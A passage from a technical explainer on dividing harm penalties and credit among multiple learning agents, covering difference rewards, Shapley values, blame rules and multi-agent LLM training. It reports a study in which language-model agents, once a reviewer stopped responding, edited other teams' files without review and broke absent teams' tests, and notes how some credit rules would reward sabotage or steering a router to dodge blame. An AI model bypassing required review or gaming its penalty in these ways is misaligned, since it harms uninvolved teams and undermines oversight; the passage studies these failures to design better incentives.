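With squared harm, the shared penalty's score falls roughly as 2/√n, while the difference penalty's rises roughly as √(2n) because a robot's average effect grows in proportion to the number of robots and the variation in that effect grows only with the square root. Averaging over T tries of each route multiplies a score by √T. With ten robots, a robot therefore needs about 50 times as many tries under the shared penalty as under the difference penalty to see its effect equally clearly. With a hundred robots, it needs about 5,000 times as many. Wolpert proved in general that the gain from subtracting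 is large whenever the part of the total that an agent can't affect varies much more than the part it can.

How much the difference penalty improves on the shared penalty depends on how harm grows with the number of robots in the corridor. With the all-or-nothing harm from the earlier table and ten robots, the shared penalty scores 0.31 and the difference penalty only 0.39. Robot i's route changes that harm only when exactly two other robots are in the corridor, which happens 7% of the time.

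These figures assume that the other robots choose at random. If they followed fixed routes, the noise would be zero and the shared penalty would be a clear signal. The noise comes from robots that are still exploring or changing their routes, so it is worst early in training, when each robot most needs a clear signal.

A robot also learns from its task value minus the penalty, which makes the right choice harder to learn. Suppose the corridor is again worth 8. Entering then adds 8 in task value and an average of 10 in penalty, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 2 while the noise stays the same. The difference penalty's score drops from 4.71 to 0.94 and the shared penalty's from 0.65 to 0.13. To raise its score to 2, a robot would need about 5 tries of each route with the difference penalty and about 240 with the shared one. Close decisions take longer to learn, although mistakes in them also lose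 less reward. Doubling the penalty leaves its own learnability unchanged, but it changes the gap between task value and penalty.

A better learning algorithm helps only up to a point. Wolpert notes that even an agent that makes the best possible use of its data can choose badly in its actual situation, because the data contain too little information about what the other agents are doing.

### When a penalty can be both factored and perfectly learnable

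The difference penalty still has some noise when harm is squared. The earlier example with the product of two numbers showed why a better formula can't always remove this noise. Wolpert and Tumer state the general result that a collective can't always be factored and also have zero opacity for every agent.

Wolpert's proof puts a limit on how learnable a factored signal can be when an agent's better move depends on the others. The robot that parks its shelf across the corridor entrance is such a case, if the parked shelf is itself a slight nuisance with a harm of 1. When five robots are on their way, parking cuts the harm from 25 to 1. When none are coming, parking raises it from 0 to 1. If the two situations are equally likely, the difference penalty has a learnability of 1.3, and every factored penalty scores below 2. (Wolpert's footnote gives the limit as 1, but the usual formula for variance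 gives 2. Either way, it is finite.)

Without parking, whether both properties are possible in the corridor depends on what the penalty has to be factored with respect to.

For total harm alone, a perfectly learnable penalty assigns a fixed value to each of robot i's moves. To be factored, those values must rank the moves in the same order as total harm does, whatever the other robots do. This is possible exactly when the other robots' moves never change that order. The designer can then set the penalty for each move by its rank from least to most harmful. With squared harm, the own-effect penalty already does this, as a flat penalty of 1 for entering. With all-or-nothing harm, a flat penalty isn't quite factored because it penalizes harmless moves, though it never rewards a harmful one.

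The full objective, G, is more demanding. The previous section showed that a penalty which works for every task reward must change by exactly as much as total harm does. If robot i's penalty is also a fixed charge q_i(a) for each move a, then

q_i(a) − q_i(b) = H(a, o) − H(b, o)  for every o.

The left side doesn't contain o, so the right side can't depend on it either. Each robot's switch must add the same amount to the harm whatever the others are doing. Now start with every robot on the detour and move them to their actual routes one at a time. Each move adds its fixed amount, so

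H = H(all on the detour) + the sum over robots of [q_i(actual route) − q_i(detour)].

This is additive harm. Conversely, if harm is additive, each robot can be penalized for its own part. The own-effect penalty and the difference penalty are then the same, and both are exact. So for G, a designer can have both properties in full for every robot only if harm is additive across robots.

A designer who knows the task rewards can sometimes do better. In the earlier example, where the corridor is worth 8 and harm is squared, each of the first four robots to enter raises G. If the building has only four robots, a flat charge of 1 is both factored with respect to G and perfectly learnable. With a fifth robot, whether a robot should enter would depend on how many others were inside.

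The trade-off therefore comes from interaction between the agents, not from their number alone. A hundred robots that each leave scuff marks on the floor can all have a perfect penalty, but two robots that crowd each other can't if the penalty has to work for every task reward. More agents do add a lot of noise to a shared penalty, as the table shows, but a designer can avoid that noise when harm is additive.

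Deshmukh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated teams whose members acted in turn. They knew the exact effect of each agent's action on the expected team reward, and measured how far various estimates were from it. When rewards were additive, their method's error stayed nearly flat as the team grew to 16 agents. At that size, giving every agent the same credit produced about 30 times as much error. When they kept the team at four agents and strengthened the interactions, their method's error rose.

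Some of that rise came from the method, which assumed additive rewards when it estimated each agent's part. In a two-agent game where the reward depended entirely on the combination of moves, adding terms for pairs of actions cut the error for the second agent from 1.74 to 0.64. A better model can therefore remove part of the error that interaction causes, but it can't make an agent's true effect independent of the others, which the additivity condition requires.

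The same experiments suggest that small teams don't need individual credit. Two agents learned slightly better from the plain shared reward, falling short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.116, compared with 0.125 under individual credit. The two methods performed equally well with four agents, and individual credit did better with ten, with a shortfall of 0.102 compared with 0.125 for the shared reward. These figures are averages over several strengths of interaction.

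### Telling agents what they broke

A robot that receives only numbers has to work out its effect by averaging, but a language model can also read an explanation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how agents that harm others while trying to help respond to a stated penalty and to written feedback.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared code repository and have no shared reward. Each can edit only the files it owns, and changes to anyone else's files must go through a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Alice's tasks need changes to Bob's files, and Bob can make them without review. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. Other teams also depend on those files but have no agent present to object. In a "trap" task, the obvious change breaks something for an absent team, while a more careful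 change would serve Alice equally well. For example, Bob might raise a size limit for every service when only Alice's service needs a new setting. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them.

Across four models, 43.7% of the favours in trap tasks were harmful. The share varied from almost none for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one condition. The researchers tested the remedies on a single model, GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs of ten trap tasks for each remedy. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

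| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful favours | Share harmful | Alice's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 155 (77.5%) | 68 | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 141 (70.5%) | 34 | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 165 (82.5%) | 42 | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 174 (87.0%) | 36 | 20.7% | 83.5% |

Agents earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed, and every agent in the channel lost 10 points for each test that failed for an absent team. Under this shared penalty, the number of harmful favours halved and safe favours rose from 87 to 107, so the penalty mostly moved Bob towards safer ways of helping. It also discouraged him from doing some favours altogether. In one case, Bob safely gave Alice's service its own setting when there was no penalty. With the penalty, he endorsed the same change but didn't make it, and Alice kept asking the absent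 reviewer.

The feedback conditions had no penalty. Before each new task, raw feedback listed the tests that had failed for other teams, the changed files that caused the failures and who had edited them. Causal feedback also named the exact item in the code that, if restored, would fix the failure. Both reduced the harmful share about as much as the penalty did, and Bob did more favours than before. Telling this model about the damage seems to have been enough to change its behaviour, without any loss of points.

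The penalty's effect is hard to isolate because agents in that condition also received a running record of how many tests they had broken. The experiment also doesn't test learning from a noisy penalty, since the researchers stated the rule in the prompt and didn't retrain the model. A shared penalty is easiest to trace with two agents, especially when only one can edit the files in question, so Bob had little trouble working out whose change had lost the points. With fifty agents editing the same files, each would learn much less from the record of lost points, while causal feedback would still identify the change responsible.

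The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between 25.5% and 20.7% is about one standard error, even if we treat every favour as independent. Raw feedback also named the files and their editors, so it already included most of the information about who did what.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried plain rules on a mix of trap and harmless tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, but the harmful share stayed at about 44%, because Bob could still see Alice's requests in the shared channel and acted on them unasked. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed ended all favours, including the harmless ones.

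## Choose what to subtract from total harm

Subtracting a term that robot i can't affect keeps the penalty factored, so a designer can choose the term purely for a clearer signal. With ten robots, subtracting the harm with robot i on the detour raised learnability from 0.65 to 4.71, though another choice does better.

Take the same ten robots, each entering the corridor with probability one half, with harm of k² and m other robots inside. Suppose the designer subtracts the average of the harm with robot i in the corridor and the harm with it on the detour:

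D = ½(m + 1)² + ½m² = m² + m + ½

Robot i's penalty is then m + ½ in the corridor and −(m + ½) on the detour, so it gets a bonus for taking the detour. The gap between the two penalties is still 2m + 1, which averages 10, but each penalty now has a variance of only 2.25. The noise is therefore 1.5, and the learnability is 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.67. With a hundred robots, the gap averages 100 and the noise is 4.97, so the learnability is 20.1 instead of 14.2. In both cases a robot needs half as many tries as under the difference penalty.

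This is the **average-action penalty**, which subtracts the expected harm over robot i's possible actions. Wolpert and Tumer called the reward version the "aristocrat utility". They derived it as the clearest signal subtraction can produce, under approximations they described as usually benign.

### The noise that subtraction can't remove

Let δ be the harm that robot i adds by entering, here 2m + 1, and let Z be the average of its two charges. Robot i pays Z + δ/2 in the corridor and Z − δ/2 on the detour. When the variances of the two charges are averaged, the cross terms cancel and leave

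average variance = Var(Z) + ¼Var(δ)

Whatever is subtracted lowers both charges by the same amount, so it changes Z but not δ. The average-action penalty makes Z exactly zero. The table shows this for ten robots and also includes a deliberately bad choice, which replaces robot i with five robots.

| Subtracted term | Charge in the corridor | Charge on the detour | Var(Z) | ¼Var(δ) | Learnability |
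| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (shared penalty) | (m + 1)² | m² | 234 | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| Harm with five robots in i's place | −8m − 24 | −10m − 25 | 182.25 | 2.25 | 0.74 |
| Harm with i in the corridor | 0 | −(2m + 1) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.71 |
| Harm with i on the detour | 2m + 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.71 |
| Average of the last two | m + ½ | −(m + ½) | 0 | 2.25 | 6.67 |

All five penalties are factored. The 2.25 that remains in every row comes from interaction, because robot i's effect varies with how many others are inside. With additive harm, δ is always 1 and this noise disappears. With the all-or-nothing harm from the earlier table, δ is usually 0 and occasionally 10, and interaction makes up about a third of the shared penalty's variance. In that case, the average-action penalty scores 0.55 and the shared penalty 0.31, so a robot needs about a third as many tries with the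 average-action penalty as with the shared penalty. With squared harm, it needs about a hundredth as many.

If robot i enters the corridor with some other probability q, the best subtraction gives the corridor harm a weight of q. For a robot that enters one day in ten, this is almost the same as subtracting the harm on the detour and improves learnability by only 5%, so the detour is a good baseline for robots that mostly take it. For a robot that enters nine days in ten, learnability more than triples.

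A designer may also clip the penalty at zero to stop robots from interfering with others. With equal weights, clipping removes the bonus on the detour and halves the gap between the charges. If the corridor is worth 8, eight robots then enter instead of four, and G falls from 16 to 0. Designers should therefore clip only a penalty that is zero for the default.

### When the robot's habits change

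The average depends on how often robot i takes each route, and that changes as it learns. Suppose four other robots are in the corridor every day, so entering adds 9 to the harm. The corridor is worth 8, so robot i should take the detour.

At first the robot enters the corridor half the time. Its penalty is 4.5 in the corridor and −4.5 on the detour, which leaves a net reward of 3.5 for the corridor and 4.5 for the detour. It therefore learns to prefer the detour. Once it enters the corridor only one day in ten, the subtracted average is close to the harm on the detour, and the penalties become 8.1 and −0.9. The net reward for the detour falls to 0.9, so a robot that still estimates the corridor's net reward at 3.5 goes back to the corridor.

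Wolpert and Tumer identified this as a self-consistency problem. An agent given the average-action signal for its current habits will change those habits, and the signal will then be wrong. If the average is exact and constantly updated, a robot's mean charge is also zero whatever its habits are. A training method that compares whole policies by their average charge, as evolutionary search does, would therefore get no information about harm from it.

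Wolpert and Tumer solved this by fixing the alternative in advance. They guessed that each agent chooses uniformly among its moves, and replaced its actual move with the average of those moves, even if no agent could make that average move. In the corridor, this replaces robot i with half a robot. The subtracted harm is (m + ½)² = m² + m + ¼, which differs from the exact average harm only by a constant, so the learnability is again 6.67.

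The half-robot penalty works well here because squared harm is smooth. Under all-or-nothing harm, two and a half robots cause no more harm than two, because both fall below the threshold of three. The half-robot penalty is then identical to the difference penalty and scores 0.39. Averaging the two harms instead of the two actions, with the weights fixed at one half, scores 0.55. This takes two evaluations of the harm function for each robot, and it avoids the self-consistency problem because the weights never change.

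### Early experiments with the choice

Wolpert and Tumer's original wonderful life utility fixed the agent's move at zero. In 2001, their *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* tested whether the fixed value mattered. It returned to the bar problem, with 60 agents that each picked one of seven nights, and compared three replacements for an agent's move: staying at home, attending every night, and attending one-seventh of each night. The results are averages over 100 runs.

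Agents with the one-seventh replacement quickly reached the best possible result. Agents whose choice was compared with staying at home did quite well. Agents whose choice was compared with attending every night did very poorly, as did agents that received the whole week's reward, even though both of these signals were factored. Attending all seven nights is far from anything an agent could do, much like replacing one robot with five.

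Wolpert and Tumer then made each agent attend several nights a week. As the number of nights rose to six, attending every night came close to the average move, and agents that used it as the replacement caught up with those that used the average. The average also worked across a wider range of settings for how randomly the agents explored, even though it assumed uniform choices, which stopped being true once the agents began to learn.

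The average signal did need more information, because an agent had to know the attendance on all seven nights to calculate it, while the stay-at-home signal needed only the attendance on the agent's own night. The corridor example has the same trade-off. Under the difference penalty, a robot on the detour always has a penalty of zero, but under the average-action penalty it gets a bonus that depends on how many robots are in the corridor.

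An "absent" agent isn't always a good baseline. Wolpert and colleagues simulated people who each chose three of four music formats. A signal that compared each person with someone who chose no formats did worse than one that compared them with someone who chose all four. People couldn't actually choose none or all four, but four is closer to the three they did choose.

In 2003, Tumer and Wolpert tested the average-action utility on a harder problem. The task was to choose, from a collection of faulty measuring devices that each had its own error, a subset whose average error was as close to zero as possible. One agent per device decided whether to include it. The agents' choices interact strongly, because a device that reads too high helps if the other chosen devices read too low and hurts if they don't.

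The experiments used between 100 and 1,000 agents and averaged each data point over 1,000 runs. With 100 agents, the average-action utility gave the best results, greedy search came second, and agents that learned from the overall error struggled. The gap between the average-action utility and greedy search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000. Only the average-action agents improved faster than random selection as devices were added. But each run lasted only 200 steps, too short for simulated annealing to beat greedy search, so the twentyfold gap is relative to a search method that had very little time.

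### Baselines for gradient training

Many current systems learn by *policy gradients*, which avoid the self-consistency problem. Such a learner stores the probability of taking each route rather than an estimate of the route's reward. After each try, it makes the route it took more or less likely depending on the signal.

For a robot that enters with probability q, the standard update is proportional to (1 − q) times the charge after entering, and to −q times the charge after a detour. If the designer subtracts some amount B from both charges, the average update changes by

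q(1 − q)B − (1 − q)qB = 0.

B cancels out of the average update even if it depends on q, as long as it doesn't depend on which route the robot took that day. The average update is therefore q(1 − q) times the harm that entering adds, which is the slope of expected harm. A signal with this property is *gradient-correct*, meaning that training on it changes the agent's policy, on average, in the same direction as training on the system objective.

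In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) used this to train teams of units in the video game StarCraft. During training, a central network estimated the value of every action an agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The method averaged these values, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each action, and subtracted the average from the value of the action the agent took. This is the aristocrat utility again. The average depends on the agent's policy, but this does no harm because the average's expected contribution to the gradient is zero. The designer also doesn't have to pick a default action, which Foerster and colleagues note can be difficult. On average, the teams did better than those trained with the other methods of the same type that the researchers tested.

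Gradient-correctness is a weaker condition than factoredness because the signal only has to be right on average. If each of the nine other robots enters half the time, entering adds 10 to the harm on average. A flat penalty of 10 is therefore gradient-correct and has no noise from the other robots, although it is too high on quiet days and too low on busy ones. The designer would have to keep updating it as the robots change how often they enter. If it stayed at 10 and the corridor were worth 8, every robot would learn to stay out and G would be 0.

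Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, calculated how much variance a learner adds by using actual joint outcomes instead of such averages over the other agents. Their upper limit on this extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents. With the baseline from Foerster and colleagues, the limit no longer depends on the number of agents, but it still depends on the size of the agent's own effect. That effect can be large, for instance when one agent can undo all its teammates' errors.

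They also found that the least noisy baseline for gradient training gives rare actions more weight than the agent's own average does, because a rare action causes a large update when it happens. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 11.7, and subtracting it gives a gradient variance of 1,015. The least noisy baseline is about 43.7, which reduces the variance to 673.

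The result is more extreme in the corridor. Suppose robot i enters one day in ten and the others keep to fixed routes. The standard deviation of a single update is 2.7 times its mean with the average-action penalty and 3 times with the difference penalty. If the designer reverses the weights, subtracting 90% of the harm with robot i in the corridor plus 10% of the harm with it on the detour, every update is the same. Learnability led to the opposite weights because it measures the noise in the charge but not the size of the update. Minimizing update noise and maximizing learnability give the same weights only when the robot enters half the time.

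The better baseline helps more in some tasks than in others. In experiments by Kuba and colleagues, it cut the variability in the gradient's size by two-thirds in one StarCraft task but by only about 9% in a task where six agents controlled a simulated running robot.

### Teams of language models

Language models have too many possible outputs to average over exactly, so their trainers have to estimate the subtracted term. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the reward the team would have received without an agent leaves that agent's gradient unbiased, provided this reward doesn't depend on what the agent did in the current run.

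*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives a more general account. It covers systems in which several agents each produce an answer, a router picks one, and only that answer receives a reward. Giving every agent this reward produces a correct but noisy gradient. A common alternative, winner-take-all, rewards only the agent whose answer the router picked.

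Winner-take-all is generally biased. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks agent 2's. If both answers are correct, removing agent 1 would change nothing, yet agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias in an agent's gradient comes entirely from the reward it takes from its competitors. Applying the same rule to harm would be dangerous. If agent 1's output does harm of 1 and agent 2's does harm of 4, agent 1 can avoid its penalty by making sure the router picks agent 2.

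Winner-take-all can also favour risk. In one of their examples, an agent can give an answer worth ½ for certain or one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The competitor's answer is worth ½, and the router prefers better answers. The safe answer earns the agent 0.25 and the risky one about 0.31, although both are worth the same on average. The risky answer is more likely to be picked when it is worth 1, and when it is worth 0 the agent loses nothing by being passed over.

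Under their *baseline invariance* result, a trainer may subtract any baseline whose expected value, given the prompt and any earlier outputs, doesn't depend on the agent's own output. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline doesn't have to be accurate, so even an untrained network would work, as long as the agent's output isn't one of its inputs.

That condition is easy to break by accident. Trainers often have an agent answer the same problem several times and compare the answers. If the baseline for one answer is calculated from the agent's other answers, the combined update can be biased. Across 40 small simulated systems with this flaw, Ben-Gal and Tong found a median bias equal to 17% of the true gradient's size.

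They also prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group of agents only if the agents never interact. This result parallels the additivity condition for a perfect penalty.

Since all gradient-correct signals have the same average effect, a trainer can choose between them by their noise. For a signal made by subtracting a baseline, Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of the gradient into three parts:

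gradient variance = irreducible part + baseline mismatch + estimation noise

The irreducible part is the same for every signal of this kind. The mismatch measures how far the baseline is from the best one. The best baseline weights outcomes by the size of the update, as in the work of Kuba and colleagues. In the corridor, the irreducible part and the mismatch correspond roughly to ¼Var(δ) and Var(Z). The estimation noise is the randomness the signal itself adds, such as the router's random pick. The shared reward subtracts nothing, so it usually has a large mismatch. A contribution signal is less noisy than the shared reward only if it reduces the mismatch by more than it adds in estimation noise.

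Ben-Gal and Tong measured this with three copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They rewarded correct answers, so the experiments measured task success, not harm. The proofs hold for any bounded score, including a harm penalty. Because gradients add, a designer can also subtract one baseline from the task reward and another from the harm. Whether the measured savings carry over to harm penalties depends on how well the designer can estimate the harm.

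| Signal | Noise early in training (shared reward = 1) | Noise after training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Propensity-weighted estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 | 8.44 |
| Winner-take-all (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent's exact contribution is the difference between the reward and what the router would have received without that agent. To calculate it, the trainer would need grades for the answers the router didn't pick, which it doesn't have. The propensity-weighted estimate predicts those grades, then corrects the predictions using the error on the picked answer, divided by the probability of picking that answer. As the router favored some answers more strongly, the probability of picking another could fall to 1%, and picking it would multiply the error by a hundred. The estimate was still right on average,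 but after training it was about 15 times as noisy as the shared reward it was meant to improve on.

The hybrid signal leaves out this division when it calculates the baseline. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the share of other answers to the same problem that reach the same number. When it used the router's own learned predictions instead, its noise rose to 1.10 and the advantage disappeared. Predicting from agreement suits maths but is a poor guide to harm. If nine robots out of ten choose the corridor, that choice may still be harmful.

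The advantage also disappeared under GRPO, a popular training method that rescales each group of signals to a standard size. This rescaling makes a quieter signal larger again, and the hybrid was 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward.

Less noise didn't improve training with three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the propensity-weighted estimate. These differences were within the margin of error, and the hybrid's average includes one run in which an agent's accuracy collapsed. With so few agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

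Ben-Gal and Tong then tried nine agents. They made the router pick at random, so every answer had a probability of one in nine and dividing by it did not produce extreme values. The propensity-weighted estimate now used predictions based on agreement. For one of the agents' roles, its noise was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. Each team contained identical copies of an agent, which learned from different signals, so luck that affected the whole team affected every copy.

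The copy with the contribution signal finished ahead of the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated higher learning rates. At the highest of the three in the main test, 4 of 10 copies with the shared reward ended more than 5 points below their starting accuracy, while none with the contribution signal did. With each signal at its best learning rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more, but the margin of error ranged from 0.1 to 20 points.

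The contribution signal beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, so it wasn't clearly better. Because the router is random, an agent's average effect on the team's reward is one-ninth of its own accuracy, whatever the others do. This makes the system additive, so rewarding each agent for its own answers is right on average. In the corridor with squared harm, the equivalent is the own-effect penalty, which sent all ten robots in.

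## Decide whether the penalties must add up to the total

With four robots in the corridor and squared harm, each robot's difference penalty is 7, so the penalties total 28 for a harm of 16. When harm levels off as robots are added, the total is too low instead. Ten robots cause a harm of log 11, or 2.40, but removing any one of them would reduce it by only 0.095, so the ten penalties add up to 0.95.

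None of this is a problem for training the robots, and Ben-Gal and Tong point out that training signals don't have to sum to the team's reward. But the total can matter if people use the charges for something else. If the robots' owners pay in money and the warehouse spends it on repairing the harm, 28 is too much and 0.95 is too little. An auditor who has to report how much of the damage each robot caused will also want the shares to add up to the total. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* gives a reason related to training: a fixed pool of credit keeps every agent's signal bounded, and a trainer can trace each part of the credit back to the evaluation of the whole system.

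A **share-based penalty** divides H among the agents so that the parts add up to H. The crudest version splits the harm equally among the ten robots. Entering raises a robot's penalty by a tenth of the harm it adds, so by at most 1.9. If the corridor is worth 8, all ten robots enter and G is −20.

### The Shapley value

Game theory has a more careful way to divide a total, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Put the agents in a random order and let them act one at a time, with everyone who hasn't yet acted on the detour. Charge each agent for the harm it adds when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders:

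p_i = average over orders of [H(agents before i, plus i) − H(agents before i)]

If four robots are in the corridor and harm is the square of their number, the first to arrive adds 1 to the harm, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. Each robot is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each gets the average, 4, as its penalty, and the penalties add up to the total harm of 16. In general, each of the k robots in the corridor gets a penalty of H/k, where H is the total harm, and robots on the detour get none.

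This is a poor guide for a robot deciding whether to enter. With squared harm, H/k is k, so a robot that finds six others inside gets a penalty of 7 and gains 8, and it enters. The harm rises by 13. The newcomer's penalty accounts for 7 of that, and the other 6 falls on the six robots already inside, whose penalties each rise by 1. Robots keep entering until there are seven inside (an eighth would break even), and G is 7 instead of the 16 that four robots would have achieved.

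When harm levels off, the Shapley value penalizes a robot for entering a busy corridor by more than the harm it adds, and this can be useful. Suppose the corridor is worth only 0.2 to each of ten robots, and all ten are inside. G is then −0.40, and the best result is an empty corridor, where G is 0. Under the difference penalty, each robot is penalized 0.095 and stays. Under the Shapley value, each is penalized 0.24, so one leaves. That raises the penalty for each remaining robot, and they leave too. G falls as low as −0.81 before it rises to 0. A factored signal could never have led the robots through that drop, because each of the first few departures lowers G.

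*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* recommends Shapley shares for teams of language models but overstates two of their benefits. It says an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work. That is true of an agent that can only copy, but if either of two agents could do the whole job alone, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. It also says sabotaging a colleague doesn't benefit the saboteur because it reduces the total credit to be shared. But if one of those two agents disables the other and the team's score drops from 1 to 0.9, the saboteur's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The framework is a proposal without experiments, so there is no evidence yet on whether trained agents would find such strategies.

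Some signals named after Shapley also don't add up to the total. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planning agent and the worker agents it directs. An exact Shapley value would take too much computation, so SHARP gives each worker a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score with that worker's part masked out. If two workers find the same answer, both may get zero, and if the task needs both of them, each may get the full score of 1.

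SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, with a reported average gain of 14.05% over other multi-agent approaches. The strongest of those approaches gave every agent the same reward and scored 30.81, which is 1.75 points below SHARP. SHARP also rewards valid tool calls, so even that gap doesn't come from individual credit alone.

### What a blame rule can reward

The corridor isn't a special case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide the gap between what a team achieved and the best it could have achieved. They proved that no rule can have all four of these properties:

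- the blame adds up to the gap
- agents whose contributions to the gap are the same get the same blame
- an agent that makes no difference to the gap, whichever others improve, gets none
- an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that is at least as good for the team

Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 0 and the other 2. Any other combination earns 0.9. If both choose 0, the team earns 2 less than it could have. Either agent could have closed this gap alone, so each must get a blame of 1. If the first agent switches to 1, the team earns 0.9 and the gap falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer raise the team's earnings by changing its own choice, so its blame must be 0. The first agent's blame therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, even though its switch increased the team's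 earnings.

The Shapley value has the first three properties and therefore lacks the fourth. Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered a rule they call *marginal contribution*, which blames each agent for what the team would have gained if that agent alone had switched to its best reply. The team's return under that best reply depends only on the other agents. Apart from the sign, this is the same subtraction as in H − D(o), and it rewards better behaviour for the same reason. In the example, the first agent's blame falls from 2 to 1.1. But the two agents start with a combined blame of 4, while the gap is only 2.

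One experiment tested this in a simulated grid where one agent steers and a second can override it for slightly less reward. The second agent planned around a guess about how often the first would act well. A rule that rewards good behaviour should blame the second agent least when its guess is right. Marginal contribution met this requirement, but the Shapley value did not.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called *average participation*. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have gained by improving together and splits that amount equally among the members who matter. An agent's blame is its average share over all groups. The total blame never exceeds the gap, and an agent that improves can't get more blame as long as the same agents still matter. In the two-agent example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73, which leaves about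 a third of the 1.1 gap unassigned. An auditor may accept that, but someone who has to pay for repairs probably won't.

An auditor also has to estimate how the agents behave. In the researchers' experiments, using a best estimate in the Shapley formula typically blamed agents too much. A cautious version never blames an agent more than full knowledge would justify, but the total blame it assigns is too low, and the researchers warn that this weakens the incentive to behave well.

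### When a factored penalty can add up

One of the four properties, that an agent that did nothing gets no charge or payment, matters less to a designer than to a court. If robots on the detour can receive a payment even though they did nothing, the charges can sometimes add up to the total and still be factored with respect to G.

A penalty that works for every task reward must have the form p_i = H − D_i, where D_i depends only on what the agents other than i do. Add this up over n agents:

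sum of charges = nH − (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n)

The sum equals H only if

H = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) / (n − 1).

Each term on the right leaves out at least one agent, so the charges can add up to H only if H is a sum of such terms. Conversely, if H = h_1 + … + h_n, where h_i doesn't involve agent i, then the designer can set D_i = (n − 1)h_i, and the charges add up to nH − (n − 1)H = H.

Squared harm passes this test when there are three or more robots. The harm k² is one unit for each robot inside plus two for each pair, and a pair leaves out everyone else. For ten robots, with m others in the corridor, one rule that works is

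p_i = k² − (9/8)m² + m/8.

The table compares it with the penalties above.

| Robots inside (k) | Harm | Difference penalty: each inside (total) | Shapley value: each inside | Balanced rule: each inside | Balanced rule: each outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 (6) | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 (28) | 4 | 6.25 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 13 (91) | 7 | 9.25 | −5.25 |
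| 10 | 100 | 19 (190) | 10 | 10 | – |

At k = 4, the four robots inside receive penalties of 25 in total and the six outside receive credits of 9 in total, for a net penalty of 16. Entering still costs a robot the full harm it adds, partly through the new penalty and partly through the lost credit. The fourth robot to enter goes from a credit of 0.75 to a penalty of 6.25, a change of 7. With a task value of 8, the robots therefore stop at four, as they do under the difference penalty.

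The rule is also easy to learn from. If each robot enters half the time, the rule's learnability is 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.67 for any subtraction.

Whether this satisfies the auditor depends on why they wanted a total. The net payments equal the harm of 16, but the robots in the corridor still pay 25 between them, so the charges don't show how much harm each robot caused. If the payments are in money, owners would also have a reason to register idle robots, because a robot that never leaves its dock receives 1.5 whenever four others are in the corridor.

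When each agent has two options, a designer can test a harm function by totaling the harm over every combination of routes, adding it when an even number of robots take the detour and subtracting it when the number is odd. The charges can add up exactly if and only if the result is zero, because any term that does not depend on some robot's route appears once with each sign and cancels. For the original pair, A and B, the result is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. This pair fails the test because the extra harm comes from both robots being there, and harm that needs every agent at once always fails.

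Factored penalties sometimes miss the total by too little to matter much. With ten robots and harm that levels off, a factored penalty can add up to within 0.0003 of the total in every situation. But if the harm jumps from 0 to 10 once three robots are inside, any factored penalty for ten robots misses the total by at least 3.2 in some situation.

A simple solution for A and B is to add a third party that can't affect the harm. If both robots are in the corridor, each gets its difference penalty of 3 and the third party gets a credit of 2, so the total equals the harm of 4. For software agents, the third party could be an account that nothing learns from.

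### The same problem in economics

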